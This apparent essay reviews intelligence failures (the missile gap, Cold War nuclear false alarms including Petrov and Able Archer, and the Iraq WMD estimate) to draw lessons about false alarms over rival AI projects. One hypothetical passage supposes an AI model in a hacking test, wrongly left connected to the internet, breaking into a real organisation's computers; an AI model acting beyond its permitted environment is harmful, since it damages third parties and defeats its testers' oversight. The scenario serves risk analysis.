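None of the agencies foresaw the Soviet decision to limit deployment of the country's first ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6. The missile flew well but made a poor weapon, because it needed enormous launch facilities and a fuel that crews could not keep in it for long. The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. American analysts saw the SS-6 tests continue and assumed that deployment would follow. General Charles Cabell, the CIA's acting director,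 explained this mistake to President Kennedy in a September 1961 memorandum sent through the president's military adviser (*Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*).

### How satellite photographs settled the question

On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. That August the first fully successful Corona reconnaissance satellite returned more usable photographs of the country than all the U-2 flights combined. Its pictures were less sharp but covered far more ground, which mattered because the United States was trying to show that a large force did not exist.

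Corona's first pictures showed no ICBM sites, and as late as June 1961 the agencies could not tell whether the Soviets had few missiles or were hiding them well. Photographs from that summer showed missile complexes under construction that looked much like installations at the Soviet test ranges, so analysts knew what to search for elsewhere. By September they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where deployment was most likely, and many suspected sites turned out to have no missiles.

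Other evidence supported this conclusion. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, had reported in the spring that Khrushchev's claims about his missiles were a bluff. Penkovsky's word alone would not have been enough, but monitoring of test flights also showed that the Soviets were still working on new missiles to replace the SS-6.

The estimate of 21 September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), made a "sharp downward revision" to 10 to 25 launchers, though Air Force intelligence still estimated about 50. It also predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the true figure was 91. But with better evidence, the agencies also became more confident that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of America's European allies.

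### Why Eisenhower could not prove his case

Eisenhower doubted the missile gap from early on. In 1958 he asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and learned that the forecasts had depended on a second factory the Soviets never built. He and his defence secretaries denied that there would be a missile gap, but they could not explain how they knew. Congress had not been told about the U-2, and Eisenhower also kept secret an American radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet missile tests. When Symington complained to him in August 1958 that the intelligence agencies were misleading him, Eisenhower answered only that the senator's sources could not know everything.

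Revealing the photographs might not have ended the argument. The U-2 had left too much territory unphotographed, and the official estimates contradicted the president. In late 1957 his own intelligence agencies forecast up to 500 Soviet ICBMs within a few years, while the United States planned to have 65 Atlas missiles by 1961. When the forecasts fell in early 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates said that analysts were now judging what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the basis for the estimates had changed. In his last State of the Union address, in January 1961, Eisenhower said that the missile gap showed every sign of being a fiction, as the bomber gap had been (Weapons and Warfare).

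### The arms build-up

The alarm shaped American policy before anyone could check it. In November 1957 a secret advisory committee named after its first chairman, Rowan Gaither, warned that American bombers were vulnerable to a surprise attack. We Are The Mighty recounts that the report soon leaked, and the public learned that the Soviets might already have hundreds of missiles.

Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, made the same argument in more detail. They tested their conclusions against smaller Soviet attacks, of 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, and thought this was cautious. But after 1958 they received only the Air Force's figures, and Kaplan says they had no way of knowing that some agencies were predicting only 50 missiles.

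Kennedy took up the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. Shmoop's *Science & Technology in Cold War* quotes a Florida speech in which he said that the Soviets would soon outproduce the United States in missiles by two or three to one. He won narrowly, but no one can say how many votes the issue gained him.

After Sputnik, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Bird and Bird conclude that it was ahead in ICBMs by 1961, and probably as early as 1959. The false estimates made the build-up easier to justify, but they were not its only cause. Sputnik and the August 1957 test were genuine Soviet achievements and would have alarmed Americans without any forecast of 500 missiles. The build-up also continued after the September 1961 estimate corrected the mistake. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the Soviets had had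 few missiles when he took office but could have built many more, and that the United States had expanded its own force as insurance.

The American build-up may in turn have encouraged a Soviet one. The Soviet force levelled off at 209 ICBM launchers between 1963 and 1965, then grew rapidly, and in 1971 it reached the 1,450 that the Air Force had predicted for 1966. Garthoff argues that American analysts treated Soviet plans as fixed and rarely considered that American actions, including those taken in response to the analysts' own estimates, could change them. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to expand, and a new leadership had replaced Khrushchev in 1964. The analysts, who had earlier overestimated the Soviet force, now underestimated it. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, they failed in the 1960s to recognise how much the Soviet leadership would sacrifice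 to match or overtake the American missile force.

### Why there was no strike

A government that believes its rival will soon be able to destroy its bombers has a motive to attack first. The United States built more weapons instead, and the intelligence estimates suggest several reasons why.

The Americans overestimated a force that could hit back, and the more missiles an official believed the Soviets had, the more dangerous an attack on those missiles would have seemed. The August 1960 estimate said the Soviets would be able to devastate the main American cities before the end of the year, on either the CIA's or the Air Force's forecast. The United States also did not know where to aim, since it had identified no operational launch site outside the test range.

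The United States could also respond to the feared missile gap without going to war. The Air Force could spread its bombers over more bases and keep some in the air, and the Navy could put missiles on submarines that the Soviets would struggle to find. These measures protected America's ability to retaliate even if the high estimates were right. They also suited the people who talked most about the missile gap, who generally wanted larger forces. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to overcome all its defences might think it had no such option.

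Eisenhower's scepticism probably helped as well, since he had already seen one alarming forecast collapse.

The corrected estimate could have made an American strike more tempting. According to the estimate, which Kennedy received during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviets had at most 25 ICBM launchers, at a few sites that the United States was beginning to locate. But destroying the ICBMs would not have prevented retaliation, because the Soviets also had bombers and submarine-launched missiles that could reach the United States, and hundreds of shorter-range missiles that could hit its allies.

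## Nuclear false alarms and what an AI false alarm would look like

The missile gap lasted about four years, which gave analysts time to find better evidence, but officers warned of a missile attack have only minutes. A Soviet ICBM would have taken about half an hour to reach the United States, and a missile fired from a submarine near the coast much less. Between 1979 and 1995, American and Russian officers faced four well-known false alarms. Geoffrey Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* estimates that each crisis probably lasted less than ten minutes.

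### The two-sensor rule

The United States designed its warning system so that officers could check any sign of an attack with two independent kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the infrared light of a burning rocket motor, and some minutes later radars on the ground detect the missile itself. Engineers call this "dual phenomenology". It works because different things cause false alarms in each sensor. A bright reflection may look like a rocket motor to a satellite, but it will not produce a missile track on radar.

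*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), written by two senators after a series of false alerts, describes how the United States assessed signs of a missile attack. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also picked up many harmless events. Officers at the main command posts discussed doubtful signals by conference call. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine calls and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. Between the start of 1979 and the middle of 1980, only four events led to the next level, a "threat assessment conference", which brought in more senior people. The United States had never held a conference at the highest level, which included the president.

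Waiting for the second sensor takes time, and an attack from submarines might leave very little. On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook a falling piece of an old rocket for a missile launched off the coast of Oregon. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call at four in the morning. He later said the call made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

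### Two alarms at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile strike. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command. It came from software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers and had somehow got into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure, as the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts.

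Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. In a memo to President Carter, defence secretary Harold Brown explained how officers had recognised the mistake (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command saw that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, while the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, it took eight minutes for NORAD to be confident that there was no attack.

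Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, tells a more dramatic story. Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to 9 November, but Forden puts the 9 November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., so Gates may have merged two events.

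Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable".

Early on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their planes to start the engines, while NORAD said it had no sign of a launch. The screen cleared, then showed ICBMs, and later the Pentagon's screens showed missiles too.

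Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had decided within minutes that the warnings were false. The officers had three reasons:

- No sensor had detected a missile.
- The numbers did not change in the way they would in a real attack.
- Different command posts were seeing different numbers.

The episode still took time to end. Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a military talking paper, gives a timeline of about half an hour.

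A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false warnings. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. When NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration on 6 June to find the fault, the false warnings returned and bomber crews started their engines again.

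NORAD then changed the test messages so they no longer looked like attack warnings, and installed a screen showing what it was sending to other command posts. Strategic Air Command told its controllers that, in most circumstances, they should compare NORAD's warnings with data directly from the sensors before alerting crews. The Air Force built a separate test centre for $16 million to prevent a repeat of the 1979 alarm, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

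### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The system reported with its highest level of confidence that the United States had launched one missile, then four more.

According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the most likely cause was that the sun, the satellite and an American missile field in Montana had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensor. Soviet engineers had chosen the viewing angle to reduce reflections, but in this rare alignment the angle made the reflections much stronger.

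The satellites were supposed to give Soviet leaders as much as 30 minutes of warning instead of the 15 that radar allowed. Chatham House, a London research institute, cites an estimate that this left 8 to 15 minutes for checks. Petrov told his superiors the alarm was false. He thought the Americans would begin a war with a massive attack, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, which the Soviet Union had rushed into service. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalled that another group of operators told him they had registered no missiles. He later put the odds that the warning was real at 50-50.

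The popular story that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war probably exaggerates his role. Several levels of command stood above him, and the satellites may have sent their warning to the General Staff automatically. Chatham House says Soviet forces were probably meant to launch only once they were under attack. If so, the next step would have been a preliminary command that made a later launch order possible. But nobody can be sure how Soviet leaders would have reacted if Petrov had confirmed the warning. Forden thinks they might have launched by mistake if the reflections had looked like hundreds of missiles, which would have removed Petrov's main reason for doubt.

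The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a second angle. It also had an infrared sensor, but the same reflection could not cause a false reading on both satellites at once.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators tracked it correctly but thought it looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Even a single missile was worrying because a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could blind Russian radars before a larger attack.

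Norway had written to neighbouring governments about the launch a month earlier, but the letter apparently never reached the radar operators. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "nuclear briefcase", which connects him to his military advisers, for the first time. Some experts suspect that officials staged this afterwards to show that Russian forces were ready.

Few Russian records are available, so it is unclear who decided the rocket was harmless, or exactly when. Forden infers that the warning satellites reassured Yeltsin, because they were monitoring the American missile fields and would have shown no launches. Russia Matters has collected the competing accounts. Some American writers say the world nearly stumbled into nuclear war, while Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks people have seriously exaggerated the danger.

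The two-sensor rule protects less well against this kind of mistake. A satellite and a radar can both correctly detect a rocket while the officers misjudge its purpose.

### Operation RYaN and Able Archer 83

Operation RYaN, named from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, was a Soviet attempt to detect an attack long before any missile was launched. From 1981 the KGB told its officers abroad to watch for a set list of signs that the West was preparing to strike first. In London these included lights on late at government offices, unusual movements by leading officials and blood drives. Each sign had many innocent explanations. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said that his colleagues did not believe the alarming details they reported, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took the reports as a reason to ask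 for more.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which staff rehearsed the steps for using nuclear weapons. Unlike earlier exercises, it included new message formats and long radio silences. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow told KGB stations in Western Europe that NATO forces had gone on alert and asked them to report signs of a coming attack. Soviet air units in Eastern Europe raised their readiness.

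Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and advised his commander not to respond in kind. A US review later attributed his advice to "instinct, not informed guidance". Perroots wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known how large the Soviet alert was.

American officials disagreed about how frightened the Soviets had been. In 1984 a US intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, reviewed the evidence and found that judgement overconfident. It concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger" (quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*, 2015). The CIA's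 *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) also concluded that the war scare was real.

Some historians doubt that the exercise brought the world close to war. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles used the archives of former Soviet allies to argue that RYaN was far from ready in November 1983 and that Warsaw Pact observers watched Able Archer calmly. Vojtech Mastny had also questioned the story in *How Able Was "Able Archer"?* (2009). Chatham House, which thinks the danger was serious, concedes that Soviet leaders' memoirs rarely mention the exercise. There is fairly strong evidence that Moscow feared an American first strike in the early 1980s, but much weaker evidence that it nearly attacked because of Able Archer.

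The 1990 review also described a KGB computer program that compared Soviet and American power using tens of thousands of military, political and economic factors. The KGB thought the Soviet Union would be safe with 60% of American power, but by 1984 the program put Soviet power at 45% of the American level. A government worried about a rival's lead in AI might try to calculate a similar figure, which would depend just as heavily on its analysts' assumptions.

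### Did the safeguards work?

None of these alarms led to a launch, and officials took this as proof that the system was sound. Brown told Carter in a memo that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". Hart and Goldwater agreed, noting that people had recognised the false information the machines produced. They considered starting the bombers' engines a sensible precaution that left the United States many steps from an attack.

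The political scientist Scott Sagan disagreed in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), building on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a system with many closely connected parts, small faults combine in ways the designers did not foresee, so some serious accidents are to be expected however careful the staff are. Extra safeguards can make things worse, because they add parts that can fail and encourage people to rely on them. The 1980 alarm fits the theory well, since the faulty chip was corrupting messages sent to check that the warning system worked.

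Sagan also argued that organisations learn less from such events than they should, because they prefer to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual. Petrov believed Soviet investigators tried to make him a scapegoat rather than admit the satellites had flaws. In the United States, the repairs after November 1979 dealt with test data, and seven months later a faulty chip caused another false alarm.

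Sagan's prediction that false alarms would continue has held up better than any claim that engineers could eliminate them. Brown warned Carter to expect more. The open question is whether people would always catch them in time. The four alarms ended well, which is encouraging but does not settle the question, partly because they happened under favourable conditions. Sagan points out that officers might have reacted more strongly in 1979 or 1980 if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the time or if there had been a serious crisis. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

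Officers had been good at recognising bad data, but Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began with similar errors. A warning system that often gives false alarms can also lead its operators to miss a real attack.

### What could set off an AI false alarm

An AI false alarm could be about an attack or a breakthrough. A government might mistake an accident for sabotage of its AI projects or infrastructure, or it might mistake an ordinary event at a rival's laboratory for a sudden advance.

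Suppose computer failures disrupted several large companies, a government agency and air travel in the same week. The failures might be unrelated, and some might come from rushed software fixes, but investigators would need time to establish this.

A government that expected sabotage might mistake unrelated failures for a coordinated attack. MAIM would make this mistake more likely because it relies partly on covert sabotage. A state that took the threat seriously would have to consider sabotage whenever a model disappointed or a data centre's cooling failed, although most of these problems would have ordinary causes.

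An AI system could also carry out an intrusion that no government had ordered. For example, an American developer might test a model's hacking skills in a simulation that was meant to be closed, but a configuration mistake could leave the model connected to the internet. The model might then break into a real organisation's computers while its testers believed the attack was simulated. This would be the reverse of the 1979 false alarm at NORAD, when officers saw a simulation presented as a real attack.

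The victim of such an intrusion might be able to trace it to an American laboratory but would not know why it had happened. If the victim were a Chinese ministry or power company, officials in Beijing would have trouble telling a failed test from an American operation. It might not help much for American officials to say it was a failed test, because they would say the same thing if it had been deliberate.

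A single misleading signal could cause a false alarm about an AI breakthrough. A model might score surprisingly well on a test because its training data included the answers, or a data centre might suddenly use much more power for an ordinary commercial reason. A forgery could also cause a false alarm. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) describes AI-generated audio that circulated during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, in which a Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert. Someone could just as easily forge a message in which a laboratory's director announced superintelligence.

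Nazir and Imtiaz are mainly concerned with AI inside nuclear warning systems. Petrov knew enough about his satellites to doubt them, but an official whose AI system puts the probability of a launch at 94% may have no way to check how it got that figure. They support a "default-to-delay" rule, under which unusual data would slow the decision down. A government could apply the same rule to warnings about a rival's AI project, where a delay would usually do less harm.

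### More time, but no clear end

The most important difference between the two kinds of alarm is the time available to respond. Petrov had to assume that missiles were already in the air. Training a large AI model takes weeks or months, and its owner would then need more time to turn it into military or economic power. Even if automated research shortened two years of progress to about ten weeks, a rival would have thousands of times longer to respond than Petrov did.

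Governments might still feel rushed. A sabotage plan may depend on a spy or an undisclosed software flaw that the rival could discover at any moment, so waiting might mean losing the chance to act. Leaders would also feel pressure to hurry if they expected the other side to strike first, or if a cyberattack against their country seemed to be spreading.

A false warning of a missile attack also becomes obvious after half an hour or so, when nothing has landed. A suspicion that a rival has a secret AI project can last for years, because searches that find nothing can't completely disprove it. General Groves still had doubts about the German bomb more than a year after the British verdict.

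NORAD's officers also knew what a missile launch looked like, because they had infrared recordings of earlier Soviet launches and practised on harmless detections every day. Nobody has observed a state reaching superintelligence, so there is nothing comparable to check a new signal against. The two-sensor rule would also be harder to apply. One ordinary commercial data centre could explain both chip purchases and a rise in power use, so the two may not be independent warnings.

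The first response to a missile warning was usually easy to reverse. Bomber crews started their engines and then shut them down. A government that receives an alarming report about a rival's AI project can also begin with reversible steps, such as collecting more intelligence or asking the rival for an explanation. But if the report turns out to be wrong after the government has corrupted a training run or destroyed a data centre, it cannot undo the damage.

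## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: a preventive war on a mistaken estimate

In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq. Their main public argument was that Saddam Hussein was hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding a nuclear programme. He had no significant stocks of either kind of weapon and no nuclear programme, so this was a preventive war based on a false positive. American officials called the war pre-emptive, but their own intelligence agencies thought an Iraqi bomb was probably at least five years away.

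### The surprise of 1991

The agencies had earlier made the opposite mistake. In November 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait, they judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had seen no formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been trying several ways of enriching uranium at once. The *Case Study* of Iraq published in 2005 by the presidential WMD Commission, under Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, quotes a later assessment that Iraq had been "much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected".

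They had also underestimated Iraq's biological weapons. Before the war they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In 1995 UN inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence of suspicious imports, and Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, defected. Iraq then admitted to making about 30,000 litres and to loading some of it into 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

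Analysts concluded, correctly, that Iraq was very good at hiding things, but they found it hard to say what would count as evidence that it had stopped. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, and admitted that they could not tell whether that period had already begun. The UN inspectors left in 1998, after Saddam blocked their work, and the United States had no embassy in Baghdad and few sources there. At the end of 2000 the agencies had seen no major step towards rebuilding the nuclear programme. By 2002, according to the National Intelligence Council, which oversees the agencies' joint estimates, analysts feared another surprise like the one in 1991.

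### The October 2002 estimate

In September 2002, while Congress was debating military action, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. The agencies had never produced one devoted to the subject, as the Senate Intelligence Committee noted in *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of its 2004 report. They finished it within weeks. Its *Key Judgments* (2002) included a list of confidence levels, which can be compared with what American-led investigators found after the invasion:

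| Confidence | Judgement in October 2002 | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| High | Iraq is continuing its banned weapons programmes and expanding some of them | Only the missile programme was active on any scale |
| High | US intelligence is not detecting parts of these programmes | A few small secret laboratories, mainly for intelligence operations |
| High | Iraq has chemical and biological weapons, and missiles that exceed UN limits | The missiles, some old chemical weapons from before 1991 and no biological weapons |
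| High | Iraq could build a bomb within months to a year of obtaining enough weapons-grade material | No sign of work on bomb design since 1991 |
| Moderate | Iraq has no nuclear weapon yet but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 | No nuclear weapon, and no attempt to rebuild the programme since 1991 |
| Low | When Saddam would use such weapons, and whether he would attack the United States with them or share them with al-Qaeda | Little or nothing to use or share |

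The agencies admitted in the same document that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes. Yet they had become more certain. In the late 1990s they had written that Iraq *could* have biological weapons, and now they wrote that it *had* them. They also estimated that Iraq held between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agents, though no earlier estimate had exceeded 100. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner points out that the higher figure came from the size of Iraq's stockpile before the Gulf War, not from new information.

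Two agencies disagreed with parts of the nuclear judgement. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons but saw no compelling case that he was running a full programme to get them, so it refused to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. The Energy Department, which employs the government's nuclear experts, rejected the most important evidence, a set of aluminium tubes, but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. It relied on weaker signs, such as attempts to buy magnets and machine tools, and on reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger.

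The Niger reports came from forged documents. The US embassy in Rome received copies in October 2002, and the State Department's intelligence bureau soon warned that they looked suspicious, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, recognised the forgery as soon as it saw them. One document dated a meeting "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday.

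Three days after finishing the secret estimate, the CIA published a shorter version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The secret text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the public version dropped "We judge that". The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* later underlined the words the CIA had left out.

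### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium-alloy tubes, and authorities abroad later seized a shipment. The tubes could have been used as rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed, or as casings for an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq already made.

The CIA decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. It became more confident when the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, said that the tubes would make poor rocket casings. But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it used the same alloy for its rockets, and the tubes in those rockets had exactly the same dimensions as the new ones. The Energy Department had circulated these details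 in August 2001. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The tubes were also a poor choice for enriching uranium. Tests at Oak Ridge, an Energy Department laboratory, showed that they could be used for it, but a prototype that Iraq had built with German help before the Gulf War would have worked four to five times as well. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges built with the new tubes to make material for one bomb a year. It was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run so many. The State Department's analysts thought the tubes were more likely for rockets, because the order was so large and Iraq had not kept the purchases very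 secret.

CIA analysts found ways to fit such facts into their theory. They thought $17.50 was a suspiciously high price for a rocket tube, although an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a less precise one. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the analysts called this a cover story. The WMD Commission concluded that the analysts had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved".

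Policymakers heard that the agencies disagreed, but the CIA also told them everyone accepted that the tubes could be used in centrifuges. This was true, but it was weak evidence of what Iraq wanted them for. In Arnold's hypothetical example, American officials likewise misjudge what China wants its AI chips for.

### Curveball

The claim that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum in Germany whom American officials code-named Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed his answers to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's agency for human sources, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

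The Defense HUMINT Service never tried to check whether he was reliable. Its officials thought their job was to pass the information on and that analysts should judge it. CIA analysts examined it and found his technical descriptions detailed and plausible. They could not question him because the Germans said he refused to speak to Americans and knew no English. In May 2000 an American official met him briefly for a medical test, and noticed that he spoke excellent English and appeared to have a hangover.

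In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite photographs showed a wall across the route that Curveball's mobile factories supposedly used. CIA analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what Curveball reported, but that some of his behaviour was typical of people it would normally consider fabricators.

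The analysts' language nevertheless became firmer. In December 2000 they wrote that they could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001 they judged that it was still producing at least three. In September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators that "we know" Iraq had developed mobile production units. The National Intelligence Estimate attributed the claim to several sources, but three of the four had supplied only one report each. One of the three later retracted his story. The Pentagon had declared another a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, and analysts started using it again two months later.

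In the autumn of 2002 the head of the CIA division that dealt with German intelligence had lunch with a German representative, who told him that Curveball had suffered a breakdown and might be inventing things. The division head passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the CIA had other good sources on the mobile factories. Several of the people who distrusted Curveball did not know how much depended on him, and the analysts, who did know, trusted him.

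The two groups met on 19 December, at a meeting called by an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director. One of the division head's deputies argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball and that the CIA should not rely on him. A weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The assistant's written summary listed five reasons to believe Curveball and mentioned near the end that the Germans might be losing confidence in him.

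On 27 January 2003 the CIA's office in Germany warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's reporting and that using it on such an important subject needed "the most serious consideration". Nine days later Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile factories to the UN Security Council. According to the National Security Archive, he had spent days reviewing the evidence for his speech and trying to remove anything doubtful.

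The division head later said he had warned McLaughlin and Tenet before the speech. McLaughlin did not remember this, and Tenet denied it. The WMD Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard some version of the doubts but found no evidence that anyone had told Powell. It noted that the criticism became milder when people wrote it down and as it moved up the CIA's hierarchy.

After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's Iraqi employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began there. He had also been abroad in 1998, when he said he had seen an accident that killed 12 workers. When the CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, which was real and six feet high. The agency withdrew his reports two months later.

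### What the investigators found

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, published its main report in 2004 under Charles Duelfer. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had apparently destroyed its biological weapons at about the same time, though it kept a production plant that inspectors demolished in 1996. Two trailers that the CIA had taken for Curveball's mobile factories were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The tubes were for rockets. Iraq had asked for such precise ones partly because its engineers, under pressure from a demanding boss, had tightened the specifications instead of finding out why the rockets were inaccurate.

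Analysts had been partly right about what Saddam wanted. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a section of Duelfer's report, concluded that he wanted to end UN sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons afterwards. But that ability had been shrinking as scientists left and the economy declined. Former officials told Duelfer's team that Iraq could not have restarted its nuclear programme in 2002 even if Saddam had ordered it to. Only a few of his advisers knew about some of his decisions to disarm, and he let other governments keep suspecting that he still had weapons. PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD* (2004) reported that Duelfer also blamed the mistaken estimate on a lack of "ground truth", because the United States had so few sources inside Iraq.

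Three official inquiries examined the intelligence. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the agencies had overstated most of the estimate's major judgements or lacked the evidence to support them. It blamed "group think", a shared assumption that nobody seriously challenged. In March 2005 the Robb-Silberman commission told President Bush that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments", according to the Arms Control Association. The commission thought it reasonable to suspect in 2002 that Iraq still had weapons, but it criticised analysts for presuming that it did and in effect demanding proof that it did not. General Groves had asked for similar proof about the German bomb. The findings contributed to later reforms in how American agencies check sources and express uncertainty.

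In Britain, Lord Butler's review of July 2004 found no deliberate distortion, but it criticised the Blair government's September 2002 dossier because officials had dropped warnings about how limited the intelligence was. Readers could easily have thought the evidence was fuller and firmer than it was.

### Honest error or political pressure

Neither American inquiry found that officials had forced analysts to change their judgements, but there are two reasons to be careful with this finding. The Robb-Silberman commission, quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*, said it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. Paul Pillar, who coordinated the agencies' assessments of Iraq from 2000 to 2005, also thinks the investigators asked the wrong question. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence, Policy, and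 the War in Iraq* in 2006, he said they had asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms, and naturally the answer was no. In his view, pressure is usually subtler, with officials repeatedly asking about the same threat, agencies putting more people to work on it, and managers approving welcome drafts more readily than unwelcome ones.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, began his study *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) expecting political pressure to explain the error, but changed his mind. He gave his reasons in a letter to The New York Review of Books that year. As far as he could tell, intelligence services in countries that opposed the war had reached similar conclusions. The American agencies most exposed to political pressure were among those that dissented, and most of the judgements were made before the pressure began. The CIA had also resisted the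 administration on another subject, refusing to confirm an alliance between Saddam and al-Qaeda.

Jervis also argues that good analysis would probably have reached the same conclusion, but with less confidence. Saddam had built these weapons, used chemical ones and lied about them for years. In 2002 it seemed much more likely that he still had some than that he had secretly destroyed them while continuing to obstruct inspectors. A careful analyst would have written that Iraq probably had weapons but that there was very little direct evidence for it.

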